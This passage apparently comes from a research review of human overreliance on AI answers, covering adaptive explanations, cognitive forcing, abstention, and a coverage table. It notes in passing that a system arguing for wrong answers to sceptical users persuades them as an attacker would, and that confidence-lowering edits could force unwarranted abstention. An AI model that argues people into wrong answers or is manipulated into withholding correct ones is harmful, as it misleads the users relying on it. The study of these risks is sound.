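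Srinivasan and Thomason also ran the science task with a real LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each of two groups. Adaptation lowered the rejection rate for right answers from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high. These rates again cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the model. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the best current models, whose errors may be harder to argue against.

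Two features of the design complicate these results. People who got a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so both the wait and the argument may have helped. The comparisons also cover moments when trust was low or high in each group. Adaptation can change who reaches those moments, so the groups may differ in other ways by then.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, proposed that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead follow a general rule about whether to accept the system's advice. Measures that interrupt this habit are called cognitive forcing. In the science task, a ten-second pause before the final answer was enough to reduce overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message before the answer that the AI was "thinking" did not help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that giving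 only part of an explanation also reduced overreliance, in experiments that included correcting spelling and grammar.

This research came closest to distribution shift in a version of the science task where the simulated system was overconfident. Answers shown with 80% confidence were right about 70% of the time on average. Both kinds of adaptive explanation still helped, and the supporting arguments helped most there. But the problems were no less familiar than before, and people learned the right answer after each one.

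That feedback and the trust rating are usually missing in real use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. Their best estimate correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51, and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

Even a perfect measure of a user's trust would describe only the user, not the question. Someone who has just watched the system succeed on ten familiar problems may trust it completely on an unfamiliar eleventh. The system would then be right to add reasons for doubt, but it would also add them if the eleventh problem were familiar and its answer correct. Sceptical users are at greater risk, because low trust prompts the system to argue for its answer whether it is right or wrong, just as an attacker would to make people accept wrong answers.

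### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. People can't adopt a wrong answer they never see, so abstention protects them even if they ignore hedges and don't check answers. But abstaining lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

This example again uses the model that is right on 50 of 100 unfamiliar questions. People accept 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, as they did before the warning. When the system declines a question, people are right half the time.

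| Answers withheld | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 56.3 |
| 40 wrong, 10 right | 50% | 80% | 65.5 |
| 25 wrong, 25 right | 50% | 50% | 53.1 |

Withholding mostly wrong answers helps more here than the warning did. Withholding answers at random hurts, because people still do slightly better with this model than alone. The benefit also depends on how often people are right without help. If they are right only a quarter of the time, withholding mostly wrong answers yields 51.8 correct decisions, no more than the 51.9 from showing every answer.

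Models usually abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, so abstention can fail under distribution shift for the same reason hedging can. On unfamiliar domains, the overconfident detector of machine-written text would almost never have abstained, even with a threshold of 95%.

The SIFT detector addresses distribution shift directly by abstaining on cases that look unlike the training examples. But abstaining cut its coverage to about half, and the approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose LLM because outsiders rarely know its training data.

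Attackers can also use abstention against users. Edits that lower an LLM's stated confidence, like those Obadinma and Zhu searched for, could make a system with a confidence threshold decline questions it would have answered correctly.
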